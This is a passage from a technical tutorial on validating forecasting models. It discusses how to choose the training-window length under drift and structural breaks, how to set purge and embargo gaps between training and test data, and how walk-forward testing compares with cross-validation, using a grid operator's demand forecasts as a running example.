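and if the right-hand side reaches 1, every old row helps. The formula favours old rows when the break is small or recent. Pesaran and Timmermann add a case that the simple formula leaves out. If the data became noisier at the break, the old rows gain value because they are the cleaner ones.

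Suppose the level jumped by a quarter of a noise standard deviation (7.5 MW) after 1,000 days of stability. The errors would be:

| Days since the break | Only rows after the break | Best window | All rows, equal weight | All rows, old ones at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1000 | 0.0600 (40 old rows) | 0.0623 | 0.0388 |
| 30 | 0.0333 | 0.0289 (11 old rows) | 0.0599 | 0.0219 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0096 (9 old rows) | 0.0526 | 0.0086 |

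Ten days after the break, training on all the data with equal weight gives a lower error than discarding the data from before the break. After a hundred days the old data are of little use, and keeping all of them at full weight makes the error five times as large.

The method in the last column trains on every row but gives less weight to those from before the break. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, developed this approach for regression, with a separate weight for each interval between breaks, and found lower errors in simulations. The table makes both this method and the best window look better than they would in practice, because it assumes that the operator knows when the break happened and how large it was.

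### When old conditions come back

Electricity demand has a yearly cycle that neither a random walk nor a single break describes. On 1 December the operator's best 100-day window starts on 23 August, so it contains no winter data. The rows most like the coming weeks are from the previous winter and are 276 to 365 days old. Fading weights with $\lambda = 0.983$ would give a 300-day-old row about half a percent of the weight of today's.

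Pesaran and Timmermann describe the same problem for a series with two breaks. If both breaks move the coefficients in the same direction, the earliest data are the least useful, but if the second break undoes the first, the early data become useful again and the data between the breaks are misleading. A window that ends today cannot include the early data without also including the data between the breaks.

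The alternative is to choose training rows by resemblance instead of age. *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels* (2026) trains its machine-learning models on a fixed 90-day block from an earlier season. It chose which seasons to pair by comparing demand in a small group of separate entities kept out of the final evaluation, where demand was higher and more similar across the cold months. So it forecasts autumn 2024 from the winter of 2023/24, skipping the spring and summer in between, and summer 2024 from the spring just before it. The operator has only one series, so it would have to match seasons using its own four earlier years.

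Temperature and calendar features can do some of this matching, but only for seasons that the training data cover, so the window has a minimum length that the formulas above omit. For the demand model, keeping at least a full year of rows and reducing their weight slowly with age, or weighting them by both age and season, would work better than cutting the history to 100 days.

### Choosing the window from the data

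The formulas need $q$, $b$ or $\delta$, which are hard to estimate from a record. In the random-walk example, the squared difference between two rows $h$ days apart averages $2 + qh$. This average rises only from 2.00 to 2.11 over a whole year, and estimation noise can easily hide the increase. Forecasters therefore usually compare windows by the errors they produce.

Pesaran and Timmermann's version of this reserves the last stretch of the training data, tries every possible starting point for the window, and keeps the one with the lowest squared error on the reserved rows. They compared it with two other approaches. One estimates the date of the last break and trains only on the rows after it. The other, pooling, averages the forecasts from all the windows and so avoids choosing. They simulated 5,000 series of 100 rows for each kind of break and measured squared error relative to training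 on everything, so that values below 1 are improvements:

| Change in the series | Estimate the break, drop older rows | Choose the window by validation error | Average over all windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.017 | 1.032 | 1.030 |
| Small change in a coefficient, halfway | 0.862 | 0.833 | 0.825 |
| Large change in a coefficient, halfway | 0.487 | 0.493 | 0.546 |
| Large change, after three-quarters | 0.400 | 0.559 | 0.563 |
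| Noise four times as large, halfway | 1.104 | 1.033 | 1.039 |

Searching for a training window raises the error by 2 or 3 percent when nothing has changed, but this is worth accepting because a large break would double the error without the search. Dropping the rows from before a break works well when the break is large, because large breaks are easy to date. For small breaks, which are hard to date, methods that don't estimate a date do better.

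The fourth row shows a weakness of choosing the window by validation error. The procedure reserved the last 25 rows for scoring and required at least 10 for fitting, so no window could start later than row 65. Since the break came at row 75, every candidate window included at least ten outdated rows. This kind of search cannot pick a purely post-break window until there are enough post-break rows for both training and validation.

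Pooling forecasts from different training windows did well when breaks were small, perhaps because it works like giving older data less weight. The newest row appears in every window and the oldest in only one, so the average forecast relies most on recent data without dropping older data at a single cut-off.

Inoue and colleagues choose a training window without the reserved rows. They first test whether the coefficients are constant, and if the test finds no change, they train on the whole sample. Otherwise they fit a second regression, on a longer pilot window, that lets each coefficient change linearly with time. They use its coefficients at the final date in place of the unknown true ones, and pick the rolling window whose forecast is closest to the forecast from these estimates. In their simulations, they searched windows from $1.5\,T^{2/3}$ rows up to a maximum between $4\,T^{2/3}$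 and $6\,T^{2/3}$. For the operator's 1,500 days, the search would start at about 200 rows and end somewhere between 520 and 790. The pilot regression could make the forecast directly, but in their simulations the rolling window generally did as well or better.

They used the method to forecast quarterly U.S. data from 1984 to 2014 and compared it with a fixed window of 40 quarters. For output growth one quarter ahead, the method often did better, with root mean squared errors 1.3 to 7.7 percent lower. For inflation, it hardly ever beat the fixed window at short horizons. This may be because the coefficients were fairly stable in the inflation regressions but moved in the growth regressions, according to their stability tests. The method also did worse in the recession of 2007 to 2009, perhaps because of a single extreme quarter.

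Djogbenou (2026), in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, extends the method to forecasts based on a few factors estimated from a large set of economic series. Estimating the factors adds error that also depends on the window, so a window chosen as if the factors were known could be wrong.

A third approach looks for the longest stretch of the recent past that still seems uniform. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) compares each candidate window with every shorter one and selects the largest in which the shift remains negligible. In the demand example, the operator could compare the mean of the last 200 days with that of the last 50. If nothing had drifted and the rows were independent, the difference between the two means would have a standard deviation of 3.7 MW, or 0.12 times that of a single row. A gap of 12 MW would be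 a good reason to reject the 200-day window. Gradual drift is harder to catch this way, because each small step looks like noise.

### Expanding and rolling windows on the same dates

*The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of combined forecasts in retail, reports that most practitioners favour the expanding window, especially for short series. A fair comparison of the two schemes requires every window to forecast the same dates. Otherwise a short window, which can start forecasting earlier, is tested on different and possibly easier dates.

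*Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) compared monthly inflation forecasts from rolling windows of 60 to 360 months with those from an expanding window that began at 360. The forecast dates were the same for every window, so the short windows left the early part of the record unused. Accuracy improved strongly as the rolling window grew from 60 to 120 months, and the paper describes any length from 120 to 240 months as a good choice. This broad range is consistent with the flat minimum of the random-walk model.

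More recent comparisons suggest that the answer depends on how far ahead the predictor forecasts and how soon after a change it is scored. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) uses a window of past forecast errors to set the width of prediction intervals, so the window calibrates a forecast instead of training it. One step ahead, rolling windows gave coverage within one percentage point of the 90 percent target on all four datasets. The full history came slightly closer on two of them, electricity and a Polish stock index. At 22 steps ahead, drift matters more, and the rolling window limits the bias but adds some noise. Coverage with the full history also varied more over time on the financial and electricity data, which an average over the whole test period would hide.

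*Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) trained an anomaly detector on windows of 100, 500, 800, 1,000 and 2,000 rows. Window length made little difference before the drift, mainly because the model had already trained on other data. After the drift, the 2,000-row window adapted more slowly than the 100-row one but eventually performed best, and the 1,000-row window came second with a much shorter delay. A test block that ended soon after the drift would have favoured a shorter window than one that continued for longer. The final detector combines models with windows of 1,000 to 3,000 rows.

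Combining windows can also be adaptive. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, did this with three types of model for UK inflation. A univariate benchmark was more accurate than a model trained on individual price changes at every horizon before 2020, and less accurate at nearly every horizon afterwards. They combined the forecasts with a variant of the Fixed Share algorithm. In its usual form, the algorithm multiplies each forecaster's weight by a factor that shrinks with its latest loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and then mixes in a small equal share for everyone:

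$$w_{i} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\frac{w_{i}\,e^{-\eta \ell_{i}}}{\sum_j w_{j}\,e^{-\eta \ell_{j}}} + \frac{\alpha}{N}.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss of forecaster $i$, $N$ is the number of forecasters, $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment and $\alpha$ is the shared fraction. The equal share keeps the weight of a forecaster that has done badly for years high enough to recover when conditions change. The combined forecast matched the benchmark before 2020 and had a lower mean absolute error at all 24 horizons afterwards. The operator could apply the same rule to a 100-day, a 400-day and an expanding window, but would also have to choose $\alpha$ and $\eta$.

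### Window length as hidden selection

Trying several windows and reporting the best one makes a model look better than it is. Published forecasts of monthly exchange rates have used rolling windows of 93 to 216 months, so an analyst can defend many choices. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, measured how often this search produces false positives in tests of whether one forecast beats another. They set each test to give a false positive 5 percent of the time. In simulated records of 200 rows, trying every window from 30 to 170 rows and keeping the most favourable result raised the rate to between 17.5 and 25.3 percent, depending on the test. Trying only five windows still gave more than 13 percent. Five independent tries would give 23 percent, but the rate can be lower because forecasts from different windows share much of their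 data and tend to succeed or fail together.

Fixing a single window in advance avoids this problem, but if a model predicts well only for part of the record, a badly chosen length can miss it. Rossi and Inoue therefore compute the test statistic for every window in a range and judge the largest against a stricter threshold. When neither model is a special case of the other and the windows range from 15 to 85 percent of the sample, the threshold for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level is 2.75 instead of the usual 1.96. They also offer a test on the average over all the windows, with a threshold of 1.74. On monthly exchange rates from 1973 to 2008, they found more evidence of predictability with these tests than with a single 120-month window, mostly at the shorter lengths.

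Running both expanding and rolling windows can also help check a finding. Lis and colleagues hypothesized that any gain from adding news text to volatility forecasts should hold under both. A gain that appears under only one may still be real if drift explains the difference.

Window length is a hyperparameter, so the operator must choose it using only data from before each test block. At the first origin, day 750, the operator could train candidates with different windows on data up to day 600, score them on days 601 to 750, refit the best one on data up to day 750, and then forecast the test block. The chosen window can differ between splits, so the test evaluates the rule for choosing the window as well as the model. If the operator instead runs every window through all five test blocks and reports the lowest average, those blocks become validation data and no untouched data remain for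 testing.

One validation block cannot identify the best window length precisely. In the random-walk example, the expected squared error of the 100-row window is 0.0225 lower than that of the 25-row window, but the standard error of that difference over 150 days is about 0.03, so the 25-row window would score better roughly one time in four. It is therefore enough to compare a few window lengths, each about twice the previous one. When two of them score almost the same, averaging their forecasts is usually safer than choosing the one with the slightly better score.

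## How wide to make the gap between training and test data

Forecasters agree that they have to drop rows at the recent end of a training window if the labels are still unknown, but they disagree about whether to drop more.

### The label horizon sets the minimum

Suppose the operator makes the first test prediction on the evening of day 751. The operator learns the label of day $s$ on the evening of day $s+10$, so a training row is usable for a prediction on day $t$ only if

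$$s + H \leq t.$$

With $H = 10$ and $t = 751$, the last usable training row is day 741, so the nine rows from 742 to 750 are excluded. For the other four test blocks, training ends on days 891, 1,041, 1,191 and 1,341. If the operator refits during a block, each refit needs its own gap. For example, a refit for day 781 uses rows up to day 771.

*4Cast Lab* (Gogas, 2026), a paper on free forecasting software, gives the same rule: for a horizon of $h$ steps, remove the last $h-1$ training rows. It is easy to keep them by mistake because the training and test rows look separate without the rule. But the label of training row 750 averages demand over days 751 to 760, and nine of those days also count towards the label of test row 751. The software leaves this setting to the user, as does scikit-learn's *TimeSeriesSplit*, whose `gap` is 0 by default and should be 9 here.

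Some authors use "a gap of ten" to mean ten omitted rows, and others use it to mean ten days between the last training row and the first test row. Below, *distance* means the number of days from the last training row to the first test row. The label rule requires a distance of 10 days, which leaves out nine rows.

Ignoring the rule does more harm the more often the model is refit. With one fit per 150-day block, only test rows 751 to 759 have labels that overlap a training label, which is 6 percent of the block. By day 760 the operator would know the label of row 750. With daily refits and no gap, every test row comes right after a training row whose label shares nine days with its own, so the whole test is contaminated.

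### Sorting rows by when their labels end

When labels take a varying amount of time to arrive, it is safer to record the date on which each row's label becomes final and to train only on rows whose date has passed. Singh (2026), in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, tried to predict when a statistical detector would begin to flag a stock's price as accelerating too fast for a random walk. The label records whether a flagged episode starts within the next 20 trading days. A run of flags counts as an episode only if it lasts five days, and the procedure merges runs up to two days apart, so the label can take about 27 days to become final. Similarly, if the grid operator's meter readings are provisional for two days, the effective label horizon is 12 days.

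Labels that can resolve early need more care. If a label records whether demand exceeds a limit within ten days, a "yes" can arrive after two days, but a "no" always takes ten. Training on every row with an answer would leave far too many yeses among the most recent rows. Waiting the full ten days for every row avoids this.

Ye and Wanjiku (2026), in *Calibration Bets on the Past*, forecast the five-day volatility of S&P 500 stocks. They assigned each sample to the training, validation or test years by the last day of its outcome window, so no training label contained a return from a later period. Used alone, this rule leaves a small overlap between training and test labels at the boundary. If the operator's test period began on day 751, row 740 would go into training because its label ends on day 750, and row 741 would go into the test set because its label ends on day 751. The two labels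 share nine days. A cleaner rule assigns training rows by the end date of their labels and test rows by the date of the forecast, and leaves out the rows in between.

Inputs follow a looser rule than labels. Ye and Wanjiku give their models 64 days of history and let it extend back across the boundary, because a forecaster would have that data at the time. The operator can do the same. If one feature is average demand over the past 30 days, its value on day 751 covers days 722 to 751. Many of those days also contributed to training labels, but nothing has leaked, because the operator has all of those readings on the evening of day 751.

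Rows in the gap can also supply inputs. Pearce, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Meteorology-driven Causal Nowcasting of Fugitive Landfill Emissions from Measured Coupling Timescales*, estimated from the weather whether hydrogen sulphide near a landfill exceeded guideline levels. Their training data ended 96 hours before each test week, and they used the rows in between as model inputs, without their labels.

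### Purge and embargo

Leaving out rows 742 to 750 is a *purge*, which removes training rows whose labels overlap the test period. An *embargo* removes further rows because training and test data can remain dependent beyond that overlap. The financial researcher Marcos López de Prado systematised both in a 2018 book. He defined the embargo for training rows that come after a test block, which occur in k-fold cross-validation but not in a walk-forward test.

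Suppose the operator cuts the record into five continuous blocks of 300 days, tests on the third (days 601 to 900), and trains on the days before and after it. Together, the test labels cover demand on days 602 to 910, so the purge removes nine rows on each side, 592 to 600 and 901 to 909. Row 910 shares no label days with the test block, but its features include recent demand, and the label of test row 900 is the average demand over days 901 to 910. Row 910 may also fall in a cold spell that began during the test block. An embargo of 15 days, which is also the length given by the common rule of thumb of 1 percent of the record, would remove rows 910 to 924.

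An embargo applies only after a test block. None is needed before it, because training labels that were final before the test began contain only information that a forecaster would have had. In their volatility study, Lis and colleagues therefore left a gap equal to the forecast horizon before each test block and used no embargo after it, because no model was trained on rows later than its test block.

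Purged rows return as training data in later splits, as rows 742 to 750 do for the second test block. *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* (2026), a protocol for testing trading strategies, notes that this does no harm as long as a gap separates each test window from its own training window.

Papers use "purge" and "embargo" inconsistently. *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* uses "purge" for the whole gap, and justifies it by overlap, serial dependence and features with long histories. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) calls for a "hard embargo" at least as long as the prediction horizon, which includes what others call the purge. It also fixes the embargo's length before the evaluation instead of tuning it, which is good practice for both gaps and window lengths.

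### An experiment on pure noise

How much false skill can overlapping labels produce? *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* includes an experiment on data where the true skill is exactly zero. Li drew 3,000 independent random returns and made each row's label the sum of the next 20. The four features were exponentially weighted averages of past returns, with half-lives of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. Past returns carried no information about future ones. The model was a nearest-neighbour regression, which finds the training row with the most similar features and copies its label. The score was the correlation between predictions and labels, averaged over eight repetitions:

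| Validation scheme | Reported correlation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled 5-fold | +0.318 | 0.012 |
| Contiguous 5-fold, no gap | +0.004 | 0.012 |
| Purged 5-fold, 20 rows removed on each side | +0.000 | 0.012 |
| Expanding walk-forward, gap of 20 | +0.017 | 0.015 |
| Hold-out of the last 20 percent, gap of 20 | +0.044 | 0.028 |

The features change slowly, so the row most similar to row 700 is usually row 699 or 701. Each of their labels shares 19 of its 20 returns with row 700's label. As in the demand example, shuffling almost always leaves at least one of these neighbours in the training data, so the model can copy that neighbour's label.

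Contiguous 5-fold trains on as much future data but has almost none of this false skill. Its blocks are 600 rows long, and at most 38 rows in each are close enough to an edge to share returns with a training label. The other rows are too far in time from any training row to benefit.

Li also removed all training rows within a given radius of each test row, and then widened the radius. The correlation was +0.340 with no rows removed, +0.134 at a radius of two rows, +0.071 at four, +0.023 at eight, +0.004 at twelve, and zero from 14 on. It reached zero before the labels stopped overlapping at 20 rows, partly because the most similar remaining training row is not always the nearest.

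A nearest-neighbour model is an extreme case because it only copies training labels. A linear regression with four coefficients would have much less room to exploit the overlap. The returns in the experiment were independent, so all of the dependence between labels came from overlap, and removing the overlapping rows was bound to be enough. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much wider the gap should be when the underlying series is itself correlated over time, as electricity demand is.

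### Why distance matters more than amount

Li's theorem covers that more general case. Let $\delta$ be the distance from a test row to the nearest training row that comes after it. The theorem compares the test row's expected loss with the loss after a swap, in which an independent copy with the same distribution replaces all the later training data. The copy carries no information about the test row, so any difference between the two losses is due to leakage from the future. If losses never exceed $M$ in size, this difference is at most

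$$2M\,\beta(\delta).$$

Here the *mixing coefficient* $\beta(d)$ measures how strongly the past of the series is related to its future from $d$ steps on. It is the total variation distance between their joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent. It is 0 for independent rows and at most 1.

The proof uses a coupling, which constructs the original data and the independent copy together so that they agree as often as possible. The coupling can make the later training data and their copy identical except with probability $\beta(\delta)$. The fitted model and its loss are then also identical, except in that case, where the loss can change by at most $2M$. The bound is therefore $2M\beta(\delta)$.

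The formula does not include the number of later training rows, so the bound on the harm is the same for a thousand rows that start 50 days after the test row as for one row at that distance. This explains how shuffled and contiguous 5-fold can differ so much in the noise experiment while training on the same amount of future data.

The bound is less useful for choosing an exact number of days. Suppose the operator's losses stay below 100 MW, and the mixing coefficient is 1 while the labels overlap and halves with every five days beyond that. At a distance of 25 days, the coefficient would be 0.125 and the bound would be 25 MW, as large as the average loss in the earlier example. The operator would need a distance of 49 days to push the bound below 1 MW. These figures cover the worst possible model, and real models should do much better. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*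 recommends setting all gaps to the label horizon plus two or three dependence scales, which is 20 to 25 days for the operator, but this is a rule of thumb and does not follow from the theorem.

The theorem does not cover drift. In the coin example, the mixing coefficient is zero at every distance, yet a model trained on flips from after the swap learns odds that no forecaster could have known before the swap.

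### Does a walk-forward test need more than the label gap?

In a walk-forward test, no training row comes after a test row, so the bound on leakage from the future is zero. The argument for a wider gap comes from a second part of the theorem, which compares the model's loss with its loss on a test row independent of all the training data, including earlier rows. The bound on the difference has a second term, $2M\beta(\delta^-)$, where $\delta^-$ is the distance back to the nearest earlier training row. A wider gap reduces this term.

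Some analysts leave a gap much wider than the label gap. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026), a study of stock-ranking models, left out 20 days before each test block because its features use up to 20 days of history and would otherwise overlap the last training days. Singh required the gap to exceed the sum of the longest feature window (60 days), the forecast horizon (20) and the time to confirm an episode (7), which is 87 trading days, and used 140 to leave a margin. The aim was to keep test rows from using any date that a training label uses, and to make the blocks close to independent.

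Others hold that the gap only needs to cover the label horizon. Ye and Wanjiku's rule and Gogas's rule both imply this. Li took the same position a month before recommending the wider gap. In *KellyBoost*, a method for choosing investment portfolios, Li (2026) measured performance with a model refitted every 21 trading days on exactly the rows whose 20-day labels were complete. The walk-forward test in Li's noise experiment also used a gap equal to the label horizon.

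The operator can see what is at stake by working out how strongly two labels are related. Suppose that 87 percent of any departure from normal demand carries over to the next day, as in the earlier example, and that nothing drifts:

| Distance between two rows | Days their labels share | Correlation between their labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.05 |

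The labels of rows 10 days apart have no days in common, but their correlation is still 0.44, because a cold spell in one ten-day period often continues into the next. The live model will have the same advantage, so this correlation is not a leak. On the evening of day 1,500, the newest row with a label is day 1,490, and the correlation between that label and the one to predict is also 0.44. A 25-day gap would nearly remove the correlation, but it would also exclude information from the test that the operator will have.

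The same reasoning applies to overlapping features. The live model's inputs will include days it trained on, so a test that forbids this overlap is stricter than real use. Overlap would be a problem if the features contained later data, for example through a centred moving average, but then it is better to correct the feature than to add a gap.

The wide gap is for estimating how well the model would do on a stretch of data unrelated to its training rows. Li needs that estimate to connect each fold's loss to a learning curve. It can also help show whether a model has learned anything beyond persistence. The label gap is better for estimating the loss the operator will have next month.

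Empirical comparisons have not shown much benefit from a wide gap. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) used several validation schemes to choose among 50 models on each of 3,111 real series. All forecasts were one step ahead, so no labels overlapped and a gap could help only by reducing dependence between training and test data. One scheme was an expanding walk-forward test with ten blocks, and another was the same test with an entire block left out between training and test data. The average extra error from failing to choose the best model was 0.28 without the gap and 0.30 with it, a negligible difference given the standard deviation of about 0.7 across series. Both schemes found the best model for 9 percent of the series.

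*Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) measured how closely each scheme's estimate matched the model's later loss. On simulated series where each value depends on the previous three, the walk-forward test with a whole-block gap had the best average rank of 11 schemes. On simulated series where each value depends on the current and previous random shocks, the walk-forward tests in blocks, including the one with a gap, ranked worst. The series were stationary and only 200 values long. Any benefit from a gap in such cases is therefore inconsistent.

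### What an over-wide gap costs

Under drift, a gap makes the model older. Take the random-walk level of the previous section, where the mean of $k$ rows has an error of about $1/k + qk/3$. If the last training row lies $D$ days before the forecast, the window contains none of the level's steps during those days, and the mean misses every one of them in full. Each step has variance $q$, so the total error is

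$$\frac{1}{k} + \frac{qk}{3} + qD.$$

With $q = 0.0003$ and the best window of 100 rows, the gaps above would have these effects on the operator's estimate of the level:

| Distance | Where it comes from | Error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | Label horizon only | 0.0230 | 4.5 MW |
| 25 days | Label horizon plus three dependence scales | 0.0275 | 5.0 MW |
| 87 days | Singh's minimum | 0.0461 | 6.4 MW |
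| 140 days | Singh's choice | 0.0620 | 7.5 MW |

Each extra day of gap adds $q$ to the squared error in the level. Testing with a 25-day gap when the live model needs only 10 days therefore overstates that error by $15 \times 0.0003 = 0.0045$. This is 20 percent of the squared error in the level but only 0.4 percent of the total squared error, because the noise in each day's demand contributes 1 to the total. The operator could probably not detect the difference in 750 test days. A 140-day gap, however, would nearly triple the squared error in the level.

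The refit schedule often matters more than the width of the gap. With the label gap, refitting monthly instead of once per block cuts the average distance between training and test data from 84.5 days to 24.5, which lowers the error by 0.018, four times the increase from the 25-day gap. Gaps can also add up. In Singh's design, each split has a 140-day gap, a 126-day validation block and another 140-day gap between the training data and the test block, so training ends about 19 months before the test begins. In one of the five test periods the model ranked stocks the wrong way round, which Singh attributes to a change in the relation between features and labels. A model trained on more recent data might have done better, but the study did not test this.

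A gap can also change which model looks best. For a random walk, the term $qD$ is the same at every window length, so the best window stays at 100 rows. With a steady trend, the best window gets shorter as the distance grows. If the level rises by $b$ a day, the mean of $k$ rows lags by about $b(k/2 + D)$, and the squared lag contains the term $b^2kD$, which increases with both window length and distance. With the previous section's trend of 30 MW over the whole record, the best window is 159 rows at a distance of 10 days, 150 at 25 days and 108 at 140 days. An operator who tuned the window with a 140-day gap would choose one about a third too short for live use.

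An expanding window also loses training rows as the gap widens. At the first split it has 741 rows with the label gap, 726 at a distance of 25 days and 611 at 140 days. The flexible model's learning curve, $0.10 + 30/n$, gives expected losses of 0.1405, 0.1413 and 0.1491.

In k-fold cross-validation, rows are removed on both sides of the test block. With five blocks, nine purged rows on each side and a 15-row embargo, each of the operator's three interior splits loses 33 of its 1,200 training rows, which is acceptable. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* suggests checking that $k(2H+h)/T$ is far below 1, where $k$ is now the number of blocks and $h$ is the length of the embargo. For the operator, this ratio is about 0.12 with five blocks and 1.2 with fifty. With fifty blocks, more rows would be removed around a test block than it contains.

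### Setting the gap by the deployment lag

The *deployment lag* is the time between the last usable training row and the first live prediction. It includes the label horizon and any other delay before a model's release. If the label horizon is 10 days, settled meter readings reach the operator two days late, and checking and approving a new model takes three more days, the lag is $10 + 2 + 3 = 15$ days. The test should then leave out 14 rows before each block. Leaving out only 9 rows, which accounts for the label horizon alone, would test a model trained on more recent data than the live model will have.

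The refit schedule determines the rest of the distances. If the operator refits every 30 days with a 15-day lag, live predictions fall 15 to 44 days after the last training row, and test predictions should cover the same range. *KellyBoost* follows the same principle. Li tuned the model on single-row test blocks because the live prediction always comes right after the training window, and wider blocks would score rows at distances that never occur in use. The operator refits less often, so the equivalent is a 30-day block.

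The gap should be wider when k-fold cross-validation is used to choose between candidates. Training rows from after the test block are never available live, so the gap on that side has no deployment lag to match and only needs to make their influence small. The operator would purge both sides of the test block and add an embargo of two or three dependence scales, 10 to 15 days. In *KellyBoost*, whose tuning also trained on later data, Li removed 19 rows before each test row and 60 after it, and used the score only to rank configurations. The winning configuration scored about nine times as high in tuning as in later use, though part of that fall comes from picking the best of many.

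To measure how quickly a model ages, an operator can run the walk-forward test twice on the same test days, changing only the end of the training data, say from 15 to 40 days before the test. If the loss hardly changes, a missed refit will do little damage. If it rises sharply, the model depends on recent data, and the operator has a reason to shorten the approval process.

When the label horizon is uncertain, it is safer to overestimate it. Overestimating by five days would make the operator's result about 0.0015 worse in the random-walk example. Underestimating by five days would leave labels in the training data that share up to five days of demand with the test labels, which could make a flexible model appear to have skill that it lacks.

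## Walk-forward compared with cross-validation: which comes closer to later error

A walk-forward test evaluates models on only part of the record. The grid operator's five test blocks cover days 751 to 1,500, and the five models train on 1,050 days on average. Five-fold cross-validation would test on all 1,500 days and train each model on 1,200 of them. If nothing drifts or leaks, the flexible model from the earlier example, with its learning curve of $0.10 + 30/n$, would have an estimated loss of 0.125 in cross-validation and 0.130 in the expanding-window test. Cross-validation would come closer to the final model's loss of 0.120. Its estimate would also be less noisy, because it averages over twice as many days.

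The price is training on the future. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* extends the limit $\alpha + \beta \leq 1$ to schemes that ignore time order:

$$\alpha + \beta \leq 1 + \Lambda,$$

where $\Lambda$ is the largest share of the record that any split takes as training data from after the start of its test block. Five-fold cross-validation has $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 1$ and $\Lambda = 0.8$, because the split that tests the first 300 days trains on the 1,200 days after them. Which scheme gives the better estimate depends on how much harm those later days do.

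### A case where training on the future does little harm

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) proved in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* that standard k-fold cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models, which predict a series only from its own past values, if the errors are uncorrelated. The proof also assumes that the series is stationary.

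An autoregression mostly cannot exploit the leakage that cross-validation allows, although the nearest-neighbour model in the noise experiment could. Suppose the operator predicts each day's demand from the day before, and the row that predicts day 700 is in the test part. The training data can still contain the row for day 701, whose feature is day 700's demand, the number to be predicted. But a linear regression uses that row only to estimate how strongly one day's demand depends on the previous day's, so it cannot retrieve day 700's demand from it. Li's leakage bound covers the worst possible model, and a smaller bound applies to an algorithm that cannot exploit the leak.

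It can do so slightly, however. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, writes each label as $y_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$, the best possible prediction plus noise. If $\tilde\mu_i$ is the prediction of a model that trained without row $i$, the squared error on that row is

$$(y_i - \tilde\mu_i)^2 = \varepsilon_i^2 + 2\varepsilon_i(\mu_i - \tilde\mu_i) + (\mu_i - \tilde\mu_i)^2.$$

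As in Wager's breakdown, the noise $\varepsilon_i^2$ is the same for every model, and $(\mu_i - \tilde\mu_i)^2$ is the model's own error. The cross-term averages to zero when the rows are independent. In an autoregression, $\varepsilon_i$ affects later values of the series, which are features in the training data, so the fitted coefficients depend slightly on $\varepsilon_i$ when they should be independent of it. Lusompa shows that the cross-term is generally not zero in a finite sample, even if the noise is unpredictable from the past. The cross-term can also differ between candidate models and so change their ranking.

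The last row of a record is an exception. All its training rows are earlier, so its cross-term averages to exactly zero. The same is true of every test row in a walk-forward test.

Lusompa shows that the bias shrinks as the sample grows but does not calculate its size. Schnaubelt's simulations suggest that the bias is small in long records. On stationary series with 8,000 rows for validation, random 10-fold cross-validation overstated a linear regression's unexplained share of variance by 0.0004 on average, while individual estimates were typically off by 0.018.

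The proof does not cover the operator's problem. The model uses temperature and calendar features as well as past demand, and the relation between them may drift. More seriously, the ten-day labels overlap. With the earlier carry-over of 87 percent a day, even a perfect model's errors on neighbouring rows would have a correlation of about 0.89. The R function *CVar*, by Caceres and Hyndman, runs k-fold on an autoregression and reports a Ljung-Box test, which checks the errors for correlation over time. A model of next-day demand might pass that test, but a model of the ten-day average would fail it because its labels overlap.

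### Versions of cross-validation for dependent rows

*Blocked cross-validation* is the contiguous k-fold used in the noise experiment, which leaves most test rows far from any training row. *hv-blocked cross-validation* also removes $h$ rows on each side of a test block of $2v+1$ rows. In its original form, the test block moves forward one row at a time, so 1,500 rows with $v = 150$ would require fitting 1,200 models. Most studies use five or ten separate blocks instead. Purged k-fold applies the same idea but uses the labels to determine how many rows to remove.

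*Combinatorial purged cross-validation*, which López de Prado also proposed in his 2018 book, tests on several blocks at once. The analyst cuts the record into $N$ groups and holds out every possible combination of $k$ groups in turn, removing training rows close to any test group. Suppose the operator cuts the 1,500 days into four groups of 375 days, A to D, and tests on two at a time. There are six splits: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD, where the letters are the test groups. Each group is in the test data three times, so the predictions can form three complete histories of the record:

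| | Days 1–375 (A) | Days 376–750 (B) | Days 751–1,125 (C) | Days 1,126–1,500 (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | split AB | split AB | split AC | split AD |
| Path 2 | split AC | split BC | split BC | split BD |
| Path 3 | split AD | split BD | split CD | split CD |

Testing $k$ of $N$ groups at a time gives $\binom{N}{k}$ splits and $\binom{N-1}{k-1}$ paths. Six groups tested two at a time give 15 splits and five paths, with about 1,000 training days per split instead of 750.

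Walk-forward testing produces a single history, and a model may fit the particular order of events in it, an objection Singh and colleagues also raise. The extra paths address this objection for results that depend on order, such as the largest run of losses a trading strategy would have suffered. They add nothing to an average loss, because averaging over the three paths is the same as averaging over the six splits. All the paths share the same 1,500 days of outcomes, so their spread shows how much the result depends on the training data but understates how much it would vary in new years. Only split CD trains entirely on days before its test period.

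### What happens when the truth is known

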